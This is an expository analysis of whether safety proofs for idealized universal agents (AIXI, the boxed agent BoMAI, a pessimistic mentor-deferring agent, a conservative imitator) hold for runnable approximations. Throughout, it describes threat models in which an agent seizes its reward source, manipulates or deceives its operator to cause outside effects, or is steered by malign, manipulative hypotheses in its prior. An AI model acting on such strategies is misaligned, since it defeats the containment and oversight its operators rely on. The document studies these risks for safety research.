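# Whether benignity proofs for uncomputable universal agents transfer to tractable approximations

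## What is a universal agent, and what would make one benign?

A universal agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that, given unlimited computation, could learn to act well in any environment that a computer program can simulate. The best-known one is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed from 2000 onwards. No machine can run AIXI, but it is useful in theory because a single formula determines its every action, so researchers can try to prove or refute that such an agent would seize control of its own reward.

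AIXI itself does not look benign. Researchers have since altered its formula and proved that the altered agents are safe in some defined sense. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proved one such result in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They concede that their agent is "not remotely tractable" but hope it will inform the design of safe agents that people can build. That hope needs an argument, because anyone building a runnable agent has to replace the parts of the formula that no computer can evaluate, and the safety proof may depend on those parts.

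### The parts of the ideal agent

In each cycle, the agent picks an action $a$ and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which together make up a percept $x$. The history $h$ is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

A world-model $\nu$ is a program that takes the history and the agent's next action and gives probabilities for the next percept. Because it can use the whole history, it can represent a slot machine, a chess opponent or a room with people in it. The model class $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of world-models to which the agent gives any weight at all. Each has a prior weight $w(\nu) > 0$, and the weights sum to at most 1. The Bayes mixture is their weighted average:

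$$\xi(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(x_{1:n} \mid a_{1:n})$$

In words, the probability of a sequence of percepts, given the actions, is the average of what all the models say about it. As the history grows, Bayes' rule turns each prior weight into a posterior weight:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ assigns to the percepts in $h$. A model gains weight when it assigns the actual percepts a higher probability than the average does. The model with the highest posterior weight is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, and some agents plan with only that model.

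The universal prior gives each computable world-model $\nu$ a starting weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains this weight with coin flips. If a universal computer's program is chosen by flipping a coin for each bit, any particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. So a model that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. If it then predicts every bit of data correctly with certainty while the rival gives each bit probability 1/2, the two have equal weight after ten bits, and after twenty the longer model has about a thousand times the rival's weight.

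This learning scheme works if the true environment $\mu$ is in the class with positive prior weight, an assumption called realizability. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) bound the total prediction error. For a computable environment, the squared differences between the true probabilities and the mixture's probabilities, summed over the agent's entire life, have an expected total of at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. Since infinitely many errors add up to a finite total, they must shrink to zero, so the predictions converge to the truth for the actions the agent actually takes. The bound does not cover actions it never tries.

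AIXI's class contains every computable environment, so for AIXI, realizability amounts to assuming that the world is computable. But AIXI itself is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI lies outside AIXI's own class, as *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Prediction is half of the agent. The other half chooses actions. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action after any history, and its value under a world-model is the reward one should expect from following it for the next $m$ steps:

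$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\, r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+m} \mid h \,\right]$$

Expectimax finds the best policy exactly. It lays out every possible future as a tree, averages over percepts where the environment moves, and takes the maximum where the agent moves. AIXI is expectimax applied to the Bayes mixture with the universal prior:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{x_{t+m}} \left[ r_t + \dots + r_{t+m} \right] \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x_{1:t+m} \mid a_{1:t+m})$$

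The last sum is the mixture, the bracket is the reward, and the alternation of max and sum is the planning. They alternate because a later action may depend on what the agent has seen by then. This also means that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because the calculation already includes any increase in later reward from finding something out. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though another agent may well do better in any single environment.

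### Why no computer can run it

No program can compute the sum over programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short argument for the simple case of predicting a string of bits. If a computable predictor eventually learned every computable sequence, a program could run it and, at each step, write down whichever bit the predictor gives no higher probability than the other. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the predictor would never give its next bit better than even odds, so it would not learn the sequence. So no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. The mixture over all computable models does learn them all, which means it is not computable.

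An uncomputable quantity may still be limit computable, meaning that some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when they have settled. Hutter (2012) described AIXI as limit computable in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is not, partly because it is too hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best is limit computable, under a suitable definition of value. But if we stop the program at any point, we cannot tell how far its answer is from the right one.

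Planning is a separate obstacle, even when the agent has a simple and correct world-model. The tree of possible futures has on the order of $|\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{X}|^m$ branches, where $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{X}$ are the sets of actions and percepts and $m$ is the number of steps of lookahead. Ten actions, ten percepts and ten steps give $10^{20}$ futures, and a robot with a camera has far more than ten possible percepts.

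### Two dangers

Even if all this worked, a reward signal stands in for what the designers want only while they control it. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that could take over the source of its reward, and neutralize anyone who might take it back, would collect the maximum reward for the rest of its life. Hutter's open questions about an AIXI robot in society include whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher. Better learning makes the problem worse, because if seizing the reward would in fact succeed, expectimax assigns a higher value to trying as the world-model becomes more accurate.

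The other danger comes from the prior. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is "malign", and Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, spelled out the argument. The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones. It can therefore give substantial weight to a very short program that simulates a universe with simple laws, and such a universe may produce intelligent life. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify the laws, a starting state and a rule for reading off an output. The inhabitants might reason that their universe is one of the programs in somebody's prior. They could then work out where people use such priors for important decisions, and arrange the part of their universe that serves as output so that it predicts those people's data well. The program would gain posterior weight as long as its predictions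 were accurate. At an opportune moment, the inhabitants could change the output to influence the decision. Xu argues that this change doesn't require a longer program than accurate prediction alone would, because it comes from the inhabitants' choices and not from extra code.

The main reason to doubt the argument is that the simulated inhabitants may not be able to do what it requires. They live in a computable world, and the universal prior is uncomputable. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that they can therefore neither use the prior nor simulate anyone who does. They can simulate people who use a practical substitute, but such a substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that must run a universe before making its first prediction is extremely slow. A commenter answered that manipulation takes only rough knowledge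 of the target, much as one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals of trustworthiness it will look for. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to think that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but listed many demands it places on the simulated civilization and guessed that the prior is probably not malign in practice. That position seems reasonable, given that both sides rely on informal estimates of program length.

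The safety proofs face a simpler version of the problem that doesn't involve simulated civilizations. For any computable environment and any future step, the class of all programs includes a world-model that matches the environment up to that step and differs from it afterwards. Until that step, Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of this model and the true model by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays at its prior value however much data comes in. The agent will favor the true model over a manipulative model of this kind before the two diverge only if the prior, or some other feature of the agent, already counts against the manipulative one.

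### Three meanings of a safe outcome

Cohen and colleagues want an agent with no incentive to affect the outside world. Their boxed agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward of the current episode, which ends before the door opens. They call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. An agent that plans with such a model has nothing to gain from power outside the room. It may still mislead the operator, because Cohen and colleagues accept that it has an incentive to give convincing answers and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognize it.

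A different kind of guarantee concerns events and applies to a pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst case among its most probable world-models and sometimes lets a trusted mentor act in its place. The aim is that, with high probability, no unprecedented event happens without the mentor. An event is any condition on the history, and it is unprecedented if no earlier step has met it. The guarantee therefore covers a first catastrophe without anyone having to define catastrophe, but it does not cover the second occurrence of any event or address the agent's incentives.

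One can also ask for bounded influence, a limit on how far manipulative hypotheses can move the agent's predictions or actions. A useful limit has to apply at the moment that matters, but the error bound above limits only the lifetime total. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, the total allowance is about 693, and a single prediction that is as wrong as possible uses up 2. That leaves room for more than three hundred such failures, at any time, and the real world surely needs far more than 1,000 bits. This calculation follows directly from the bound, though Veness and colleagues do not spell it out. It supports an objection made in the comments under Wyeth's post, where one reader relied on the bound to limit influence and another replied that a hypothesis with goals can wait as long as it likes before making the one false prediction that serves them.

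### What a runnable agent replaces

Veness and colleagues divide AIXI into learning (the mixture) and planning (expectimax), and note that both need approximation. Practical versions rely mainly on four substitutions.

- A smaller model class takes the place of all programs. Veness and colleagues use context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones and allow an efficient exact mixture.
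- A few hypotheses take the place of the whole posterior. Hutter describes an approximation that samples programs in proportion to their prior weight. Planning with the MAP model alone is the extreme case, and the boxed agent does this even in its ideal form.
- Limited search takes the place of expectimax. Monte Carlo tree search, the method Veness and colleagues adapt, plays out random futures from the model and spends most of its effort on the branches that have looked best so far.
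- A trained network takes the place of the explicit mixture. Genewein and colleagues describe pretraining, in which a large model learns to predict a huge and varied body of data, as a resource-bounded approximation of universal prediction. Such a network holds no list of world-models and no table of weights. How far networks that developers go on to train with reinforcement learning also plan internally is, they say, an open question.

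The agent that Veness and colleagues built with context trees and tree search learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without anyone giving it the rules, so an approximation can evidently keep some of the ideal agent's competence. Its safety may not carry over, because the proofs assume that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class, that the agent tracks the posterior correctly, that it finds the best plan for its model, and that its prior penalizes the right hypotheses. Whether the proofs transfer depends on which of these assumptions each substitution in the approximation breaks.

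## What was proved about the boxed agent, and what does the proof rely on?

The boxed agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), exchanges text with the operator in its sealed room. The operator also types in the rewards. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer first ends the episode and enters zero reward for the remaining steps. The agent can therefore affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after it has received the last reward of the episode.

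At the start of each episode, BoMAI finds the MAP model and follows the policy that earns the most reward in that episode according to this model. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. This is more likely when the agent expects to learn more from it, so it becomes rare as the agent runs out of things to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Their separate safety proof concerns what the agent's world-model eventually looks like.

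### Why the box is not enough

The room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but the agent acts on its world-model, which may be wrong about this. In one possible model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number a certain memory cell in the computer holds, including at some later date. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit all past data equally well.

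But the two models lead to very different behavior. An agent that believes the memory-cell model could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that puts a high number in the cell, so outside power becomes useful to it again. More ordinary data doesn't help, because it leaves the ratio of the two models' weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not show that the agent will behave well, and they rely on the prior for the rest of the argument.

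### A prior that penalizes memory

A correct model of the room can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode, because nothing outside can respond to the agent until the door opens. The model can compute what happened outside after the episode ends. The memory-cell model cannot postpone this computation, because the rewards it predicts within an episode depend on how the outside world responds to the agent. BoMAI's prior uses this difference.

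Each world-model is a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a finite table of rules. The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and it writes observations and rewards on a third. It also has two tapes for working memory, one unlimited and one with only $\ell$ cells. It alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape. It has to do its work in the $\ell$ cells.
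- Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape for as long as it likes, but it cannot write any output.

The prior weight of a model is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of memory cells the model needs and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If $\beta$ is 0.01, a model that needs ten more cells than its rival starts with $10^{-20}$ times the rival's weight. This penalty applies only once, not in every episode, so a model that needs more memory can still end up with more weight than its rival if it keeps predicting better.

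*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) refines the measure of a model's memory to $\ell + \log_2 S$, where $S$ is the number of possible internal states. A Turing machine can store information in its internal state as well as on its tape, and doubling the number of possible states adds as much memory as one more cell. Without the $\log_2 S$ term, a model could avoid the penalty by moving its storage from the tape into a larger table of rules.

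### The proof

The theorem, Eventual Benignity, concerns the MAP model $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ that the agent uses in episode $i$:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{from some episode } i_0 \text{ onwards, every } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1$$

By making the memory penalty severe enough, the designers can make it as close to certain as they like that BoMAI will eventually use only benign models. The proof combines a lemma about memory, a known result about accuracy and an assumption that links the two.

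Lemma 1 says that, for small enough $\beta$, the MAP model probably ends up using no more memory during episodes than the true environment $\mu$ does. To prove it, Cohen and colleagues take all the models that use more memory than $\mu$ and merge them into one weighted average, $\rho$, whose prior weight is the sum of theirs. If one of these heavy models is the MAP model, then $\rho$ must have at least as much posterior weight as $\mu$, which means that

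$$\frac{\rho(h)}{\mu(h)} \;\ge\; \frac{w(\mu)}{w(\rho)}$$

The left side measures how much better $\rho$ has predicted the history than the true model $\mu$ has. When the data come from $\mu$, the probability that this ratio keeps returning to some value $c$ or above is at most $1/c$. Likewise, a gambler in a fair game has at most a $1/c$ chance of ever multiplying the stake by $c$. The designers can make the right side, $w(\mu)/w(\rho)$, as large as they like by shrinking $\beta$, because every model in $\rho$ uses more memory than $\mu$. As $\beta$ shrinks, the probability that heavy models keep outranking $\mu$ goes to zero.

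The result about accuracy comes from a 2009 paper by Hutter. A model is $\varepsilon$-accurate if the probability it assigns to every event in the agent's entire future is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, given how the agent actually behaves. If the true environment has positive prior weight, then with probability 1 the MAP model is $\varepsilon$-accurate from some episode onwards. This standard is demanding, since a model that is certain to make a false prediction in a hundred years fails it today. But it doesn't cover actions that the agent would not take, so the memory-cell model can meet it as long as the agent never tries to tamper.

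The Space Requirements Assumption fills this gap by assuming that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, any $\varepsilon$-accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during episodes than $\mu$ does. Intuitively, any accurate model has to represent the room, and a model whose rewards depend on events outside it has to represent those events as well.

Suppose that all three hold but the MAP model is non-benign infinitely often. In any late enough episode where it is non-benign, it is $\varepsilon$-accurate, so by the assumption it uses more memory than $\mu$. But by Lemma 1, it uses no more memory than $\mu$ in such an episode. This is a contradiction, so the MAP model must be benign from some episode onwards. Accuracy and the assumption hold with probability 1, so only Lemma 1's memory bound can fail, and the probability of that goes to zero with $\beta$.

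### How small, and how soon?

Cohen and colleagues do not say how small $\beta$ has to be, but the proof of Lemma 1 gives an answer once the prior is fully specified. The following calculation is not in their papers. Suppose that a model's weight is $\beta^{\ell}$ times a factor $v$ for the simplicity of its program, and that these factors sum to 1 over all programs. Then

$$\frac{w(\rho)}{w(\mu)} = \frac{1}{v(\mu)} \cdot \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

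and the proof limits the probability of failure to about $\beta / v(\mu)$. If the true environment's program has a simplicity weight of $2^{-1000}$, a limit of 1% requires a $\beta$ of about $2^{-1007}$. Each extra memory cell then puts a model about 1,007 bits of evidence behind, and a model that needs a million more cells than its rival has to make up about a billion bits. A milder penalty might work in practice, but the proof wouldn't cover it. The designers also don't know $v(\mu)$, so they can't tell whether their choice of $\beta$ is small enough.

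The theorem also says only that some episode $i_0$ exists after which its guarantee holds, without limiting how late that episode comes or what happens before it. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible for an agent whose models are merely crude. The argument is less reassuring about a manipulative hypothesis, which could predict the door's effect correctly until a wrong prediction became useful for manipulation.

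A much simpler argument already gives a kind of eventual safety. A commenter set it out in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen's forum post announcing an early version of the result. Each time the agent acts on the false belief that tampering will increase its reward, it tests that belief, and the model behind it loses weight. So the agent can make this mistake only finitely many times, whether or not the prior penalizes memory use. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that did not depend on the agent trying dangerous things and failing. This is a good reason to add the penalty, but it means that most of the penalty's value lies in its effect at finite times, where the theorem guarantees nothing.

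### What the proof assumes

Apart from a small enough $\beta$, the proof has four premises.

- Realizability. Both Lemma 1 and the accuracy result compare the MAP model with $\mu$, so $\mu$ must have positive prior weight. Cohen and colleagues name this as the premise that makes BoMAI so intractable, since the agent has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.
- Exact MAP selection. Lemma 1 shows that heavy models eventually stop having the highest posterior weight. An agent that finds only a fairly probable model could still end up with a heavy one.
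- The Space Requirements Assumption. Nothing else in the proof separates a benign model from a non-benign one that predicts equally well.
- Untampered hardware. The computer must run the algorithm as written. The argument for the room also requires that no information leaves it during an episode. The proposed design puts the operator in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and explosives that go off if air leaks into them.

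The proof also relies on the definition of a benign model. Strictly, a model is benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world for every possible sequence of actions, and that feature does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. Cohen and colleagues admit that making "feature of the real world" mathematically precise would be an enormous project, and they assume only that it is possible in principle.

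The proof does not assume optimal planning. Lemma 1 covers the worst case over all policies, and the other steps also hold whatever policy the agent follows, so the MAP model would eventually become benign even if BoMAI planned badly. Planning matters only after the theorem, in the informal inference that an agent that plans with a benign model is unambitious. This inference is reasonable for an exact planner, because it chooses actions only for the reward that the model predicts, but any other way of choosing actions needs a separate argument.

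### Does the memory assumption hold?

Cohen and colleagues tested a looser claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning tasks such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. For each task, they picked the agent whose widest hidden layer was narrowest, among those that used a neural network and scored above the median. They plotted this width, as a stand-in for memory, against the number of variables in the task's state. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels.

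That gave them ten data points. The width rises from 20 units for a task with two variables to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24. The trend is clear but rough, because the task with three variables needed only 8 units and the two tasks with 24 differ by a factor of four.

This is weak evidence for the assumption, and Cohen and colleagues write that they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". The width of a layer depends on the programmer's choice as well as on what the task requires. Several of the networks are not world-models, because they come from methods such as deep Q-learning, which learn which actions are good without learning to predict what happens next. The comparison is also between unrelated tasks, whereas testing the assumption requires comparing one system with a larger system that contains it. Cohen and colleagues found no existing data on that. Even good data of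 this kind would show only a tendency, but the assumption has to hold for every accurate non-benign model.

Such a model might need little extra computation to represent the outside world. To predict what the operator will type, any good model has to represent what the operator is thinking, including plans for after the door opens, and a non-benign model could reuse that part of the computation. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* records a prize to David Krueger for an objection along these lines. Cohen answered that the reuse would have to be perfect to remove the penalty, and that no operator imagines everything outside that matters for later episodes. This reply is fair for nearly exact models but weaker for rough ones, because the operator's expectations may be about as good as the model's own forecast.

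Another commenter described a model that steers the agent by understating rewards. The model predicts rewards correctly for any action the mentor might take and for one additional action, but predicts low rewards for everything else. If the additional action is at least as good as the mentor's best, the agent takes it and receives the predicted reward. The agent never tries the actions for which the predictions are false. Cohen replied that if the model selects the additional action for its effects on the outside world, its rewards depend on outside events and the assumption rules it out. He added that if the model selects the action in some other way, it is harmless.

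The prior was revised after that exchange, and its final form may make the problem harder. The published prior does not penalize computation between episodes. A model could use that time to compute which plan would have the outside effects it favors, then carry only the finished plan into the next episode. Storing a plan may need much less memory than simulating the outside world, and the model also saves the memory it would need to predict the room's response to actions it discourages, so the memory penalty might not exclude it. This objection is an inference from the rules of the Turing machine, and Cohen and colleagues do not discuss it.

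### Simulated agents and cheap approximations

Christiano raised the most far-reaching objection in the discussion, which concerns the manipulative hypotheses he had warned about in 2016. The prior at the time penalized a model's computation time in each episode but not its memory. Suppose the laws of physics take $n$ bits to write down, while a fast approximation that is good enough to predict the room takes $N$ bits, where $N$ is much larger. A program that contains the approximation directly needs all $N$ bits, but a program of little more than $n$ bits could simulate agents who discover the laws of physics and then work out the approximation themselves. The short program would end up with the same fast predictions and a much higher prior weight, and the simulated agents could later use their position to manipulate.

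Cohen thought the comparison unfair, because the prior also contains short programs that search for good approximations without simulating anyone. If a model takes $k$ steps, then "the best approximation to this model that runs in $\log k$ steps" fully describes a much faster model, and this description is only slightly longer than the original's. He also argued that a program that does science and then betrays its user must be longer than one that only does science. The reply was that any search good enough to find such approximations would probably be a goal-directed reasoner itself, or lose to one that was. Cohen had no specific algorithm as a counterexample, but he pointed out that many powerful algorithms have short descriptions.

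Neither side proved its case, but Cohen's point about length looks doubtful. If the betrayal comes from the simulated agents' own choices, as Xu argued about the universal prior, it needs no extra code. Cohen took the general worry seriously. Christiano showed that models could avoid an earlier version of the time penalty by computing their predictions in advance. In response, Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that manipulative models would dominate, called that very high, and changed the prior.

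The final prior changes the dispute but doesn't settle it. It doesn't penalize computation between episodes, so a whole simulated civilization could run there, as long as it left behind a predictor that fit into the $\ell$ cells. A harmless search program could do the same, so the memory penalty by itself favors neither. This doesn't affect the theorem in the limit, because the MAP model becomes $\varepsilon$-accurate and any hypothesis that is bound to mislead the agent drops out. But an agent that people can run will never reach an exact simulation of the world. All its leading models will be approximations, and Christiano's objection applies in that case.

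### What the authors claim about tractable versions

Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the theorem covers any runnable agent. They compare BoMAI to minimax, the exhaustive game-playing method that came long before practical programs such as AlphaZero. They hope for practical designs, but say that anyone who adopts BoMAI's safety features should do so "with proper analysis and justification". In the forum discussion, Cohen expected tree search or something better to replace exact planning, and said researchers would have to check whether each approximation breaks benignity.

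He also sketched an argument that the guarantee might carry over. He suggested that if the agent considers only models that run within some fixed number of steps, and we treat the best of these as the true environment, the same theorems should apply and the agent should become benign much sooner. He called this reasoning "shady", and the proof as it stands does not support it. The limit on how often a false model can outperform $\mu$ holds because the data come from $\mu$. The data do not come from the best fast approximation, so a heavy, non-benign model could keep predicting better than that approximation until its advantage outweighed the one-off memory penalty.

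## What was proved about agents that defer to a mentor, and what do the proofs rely on?

The boxed agent's safety depends on which world-model ends up with the most weight. Another family of agents consults many models at once and hands control to a mentor when those models give too little reason to trust the agent's own choice, so these agents do not have to settle on a good model. Researchers published three such designs between 2020 and 2026, each with a safety theorem.

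### The pessimistic agent

Designers who could list every bad outcome could program an agent to avoid them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted a guarantee that also covers the outcomes nobody thinks of. Their agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, a number just below 1 that has nothing to do with the boxed agent's memory penalty. If $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the resulting set, the agent follows the policy

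$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

The agent scores each policy by the lowest value that any model in the set predicts for it, and picks the policy with the highest score. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so the lowest possible score is 0.

Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so it needs a mentor to learn from. At each step it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and computes how much reward the modelled mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. The mentor also acts whenever the worst-case value of every policy is exactly zero, and the safety proof depends on this second rule.

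Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually reaches at least the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. These results concern only the limit, but the safety theorem covers the agent's whole life. Let $E$ be an event that depends on the history up to and including the latest action. Then

$$P\left[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\right] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

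where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. With at least this probability, either $E$ never happens or an action of the mentor's is the first to bring it about.

The proof uses an event-penalizing model, $\mu_E$, which makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward from then on. The constant $c_E$ is the ratio of the two prior weights, $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. As long as $E$ has not happened, both models have predicted everything equally well, so the ratio of their posterior weights is still $c_E$. Manipulative hypotheses are so hard to remove for the same reason, but here the effect helps the designers, because $\mu_E$ gives the agent a reason to avoid $E$, and no amount of data collected before $E$ can lower its weight relative to $\mu$.

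Next, the true model $\mu$ is unlikely to lose much of its weight. When the data come from $\mu$, the fair-game bound from the boxed agent's proof also applies to $1/w(\mu \mid h)$, so the probability that $w(\mu \mid h)$ ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$.

If $\mu_E$ has a posterior weight above $1-\beta$, it must be in $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$, because the models outside $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ have a combined weight below $1-\beta$. Any policy whose next action causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, and if there is none, the mentor acts. In both cases, the agent does not cause $E$. The guarantee can therefore fail only if $c_E\, w(\mu \mid h)$ falls to $1-\beta$ or below, and the fair-game bound limits the probability of that to $(1-\beta)/(c_E\, w(\mu))$.

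### How much pessimism is enough?

Suppose that the event-penalizing model needs 20 more bits than the truth, so that $c_E = 2^{-20}$, and that the truth has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$. For a failure probability of at most 1%, the theorem requires

$$1-\beta \;\le\; 0.01 \times 2^{-120} \;\approx\; 7.5 \times 10^{-39}$$

The agent then has to consider enough models to cover all but that tiny fraction of its posterior. Both inputs are optimistic, since describing the real world would take more than 100 bits and describing most catastrophes would take more than 20.

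Cohen and Hutter reply that $w(\mu)$ matters less than it seems to. The mentor could choose the first $N$ actions, and the resulting posterior, used as the new prior, could give the truth a large weight. If that weight rose to one half, the example would need a $1-\beta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. But the mentor's data can only remove models that mispredict it, so how far $w(\mu)$ can rise depends on the weight of models that depart from the truth only later.

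The guarantee can also cover catastrophes that are hard to describe. Cohen and Hutter state the theorem for one event at a time, but their proof covers many events at once. If the truth keeps enough weight to protect against one event, that weight also protects against every event with an equal or larger $c_E$. A catastrophe that takes thousands of bits to describe may coincide with the first occurrence of something much simpler, such as the first message to a particular address. The agent would then avoid that action or defer it to the mentor because of the simpler event.

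The drawback is that the agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones. It even has to defer when the only new thing is the time step. Reaching step 1,000, for example, is unprecedented whatever the agent does, so if $\beta$ is high enough to cover that event, every policy has a worst-case value of zero and the mentor acts.

### What the theorem adds about imitation and incentives

Cohen and Hutter extend the guarantee beyond first occurrences by letting $E$ be the event that someone takes an action the mentor would never take. The mentor cannot cause this event, and the agent is unlikely to be the first to cause it, so with high probability it never happens. This argument requires that programs of the kind in the agent's class can check whether the mentor would ever take a given action. They also derive a limited result about incentives: the agent has nothing to gain from causing an unprecedented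 event as a means to later reward, because the worst-case value of a plan is zero from the moment it causes one.

But the agent remains distinguishable from the mentor even as $\beta$ approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter show this with a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent learns to match the mentor's value, and they prove that it ends up choosing heads noticeably more than half the time. An observer trying to tell whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will therefore become 99% certain of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that certain.

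The observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, so the safety theorem applies to it. The two theorems are compatible only because the safety theorem allows the mentor to cause the event. Together, the two theorems imply that when $\beta$ is close to 1, the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, although the agent's earlier choices contributed more to convincing it. The guarantee is weak because it concerns only who takes the last step. The agent may lead the mentor into a dangerous situation that the mentor would never have reached alone, and the mentor may then take that step.

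### The conservative imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop rewards in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their agent tries to choose actions with the same probabilities as the mentor, whom they call the demonstrator. It has a class of policies that the mentor might be following, instead of world-models, and updates their weights only when the mentor acts.

The imitator treats a policy as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of the policies ranked at or above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designers choose. There can never be more than $1/\alpha$ plausible policies. The imitator takes each action $a$ with the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it:

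$$\pi^{i}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi \text{ plausible}} \pi(a \mid h)$$

Where the plausible policies disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, $\theta$, the imitator asks the mentor to act.

This rule limits what a manipulative hypothesis can do. If the mentor's true policy, $\pi^m$, is among the plausible ones, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. A manipulative policy that suddenly assigns a high probability to a harmful action therefore cannot make the imitator more likely to take it. It can only lower the probability of other actions, which makes the imitator more likely to call the mentor, whose answer is then evidence against the manipulative policy. Including the mentor's own choices, the total probability of an action is at most $(1+\theta)$ times what it would be if the mentor always acted,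 so an action the mentor would never take has probability zero.

The true policy remains plausible forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^m)$, where $w(\pi^m)$ is its prior weight. To keep the probability of failure below $\delta$, the designers therefore need

$$\alpha < \delta\, w(\pi^m)$$

They have to estimate $w(\pi^m)$, and Cohen and colleagues say that they can offer no general guidance on how.

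A rule that always asked the mentor would satisfy the safety result trivially, so the other half of the proof limits the asking. If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^m)} + 12\right)$$

The cube arises because the imitator learns only when it asks. Cohen and colleagues first prove a new bound on the squared disagreement among plausible models for the case where every step provides data. The imitator gets data from a step only with probability $\theta$, which adds a third factor of $\theta$. A finite sum of cubes means the query probability must go to zero, but the number of queries can still be infinite. For example, if $\theta_t$ shrank like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes would have a finite sum while the expected number of queries grew without limit.

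### How loose are the imitator's bounds?

Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives 12 unknown probabilities and about half a million possible policies. A client leaves once convinced that the recommendations no longer follow the right probabilities.

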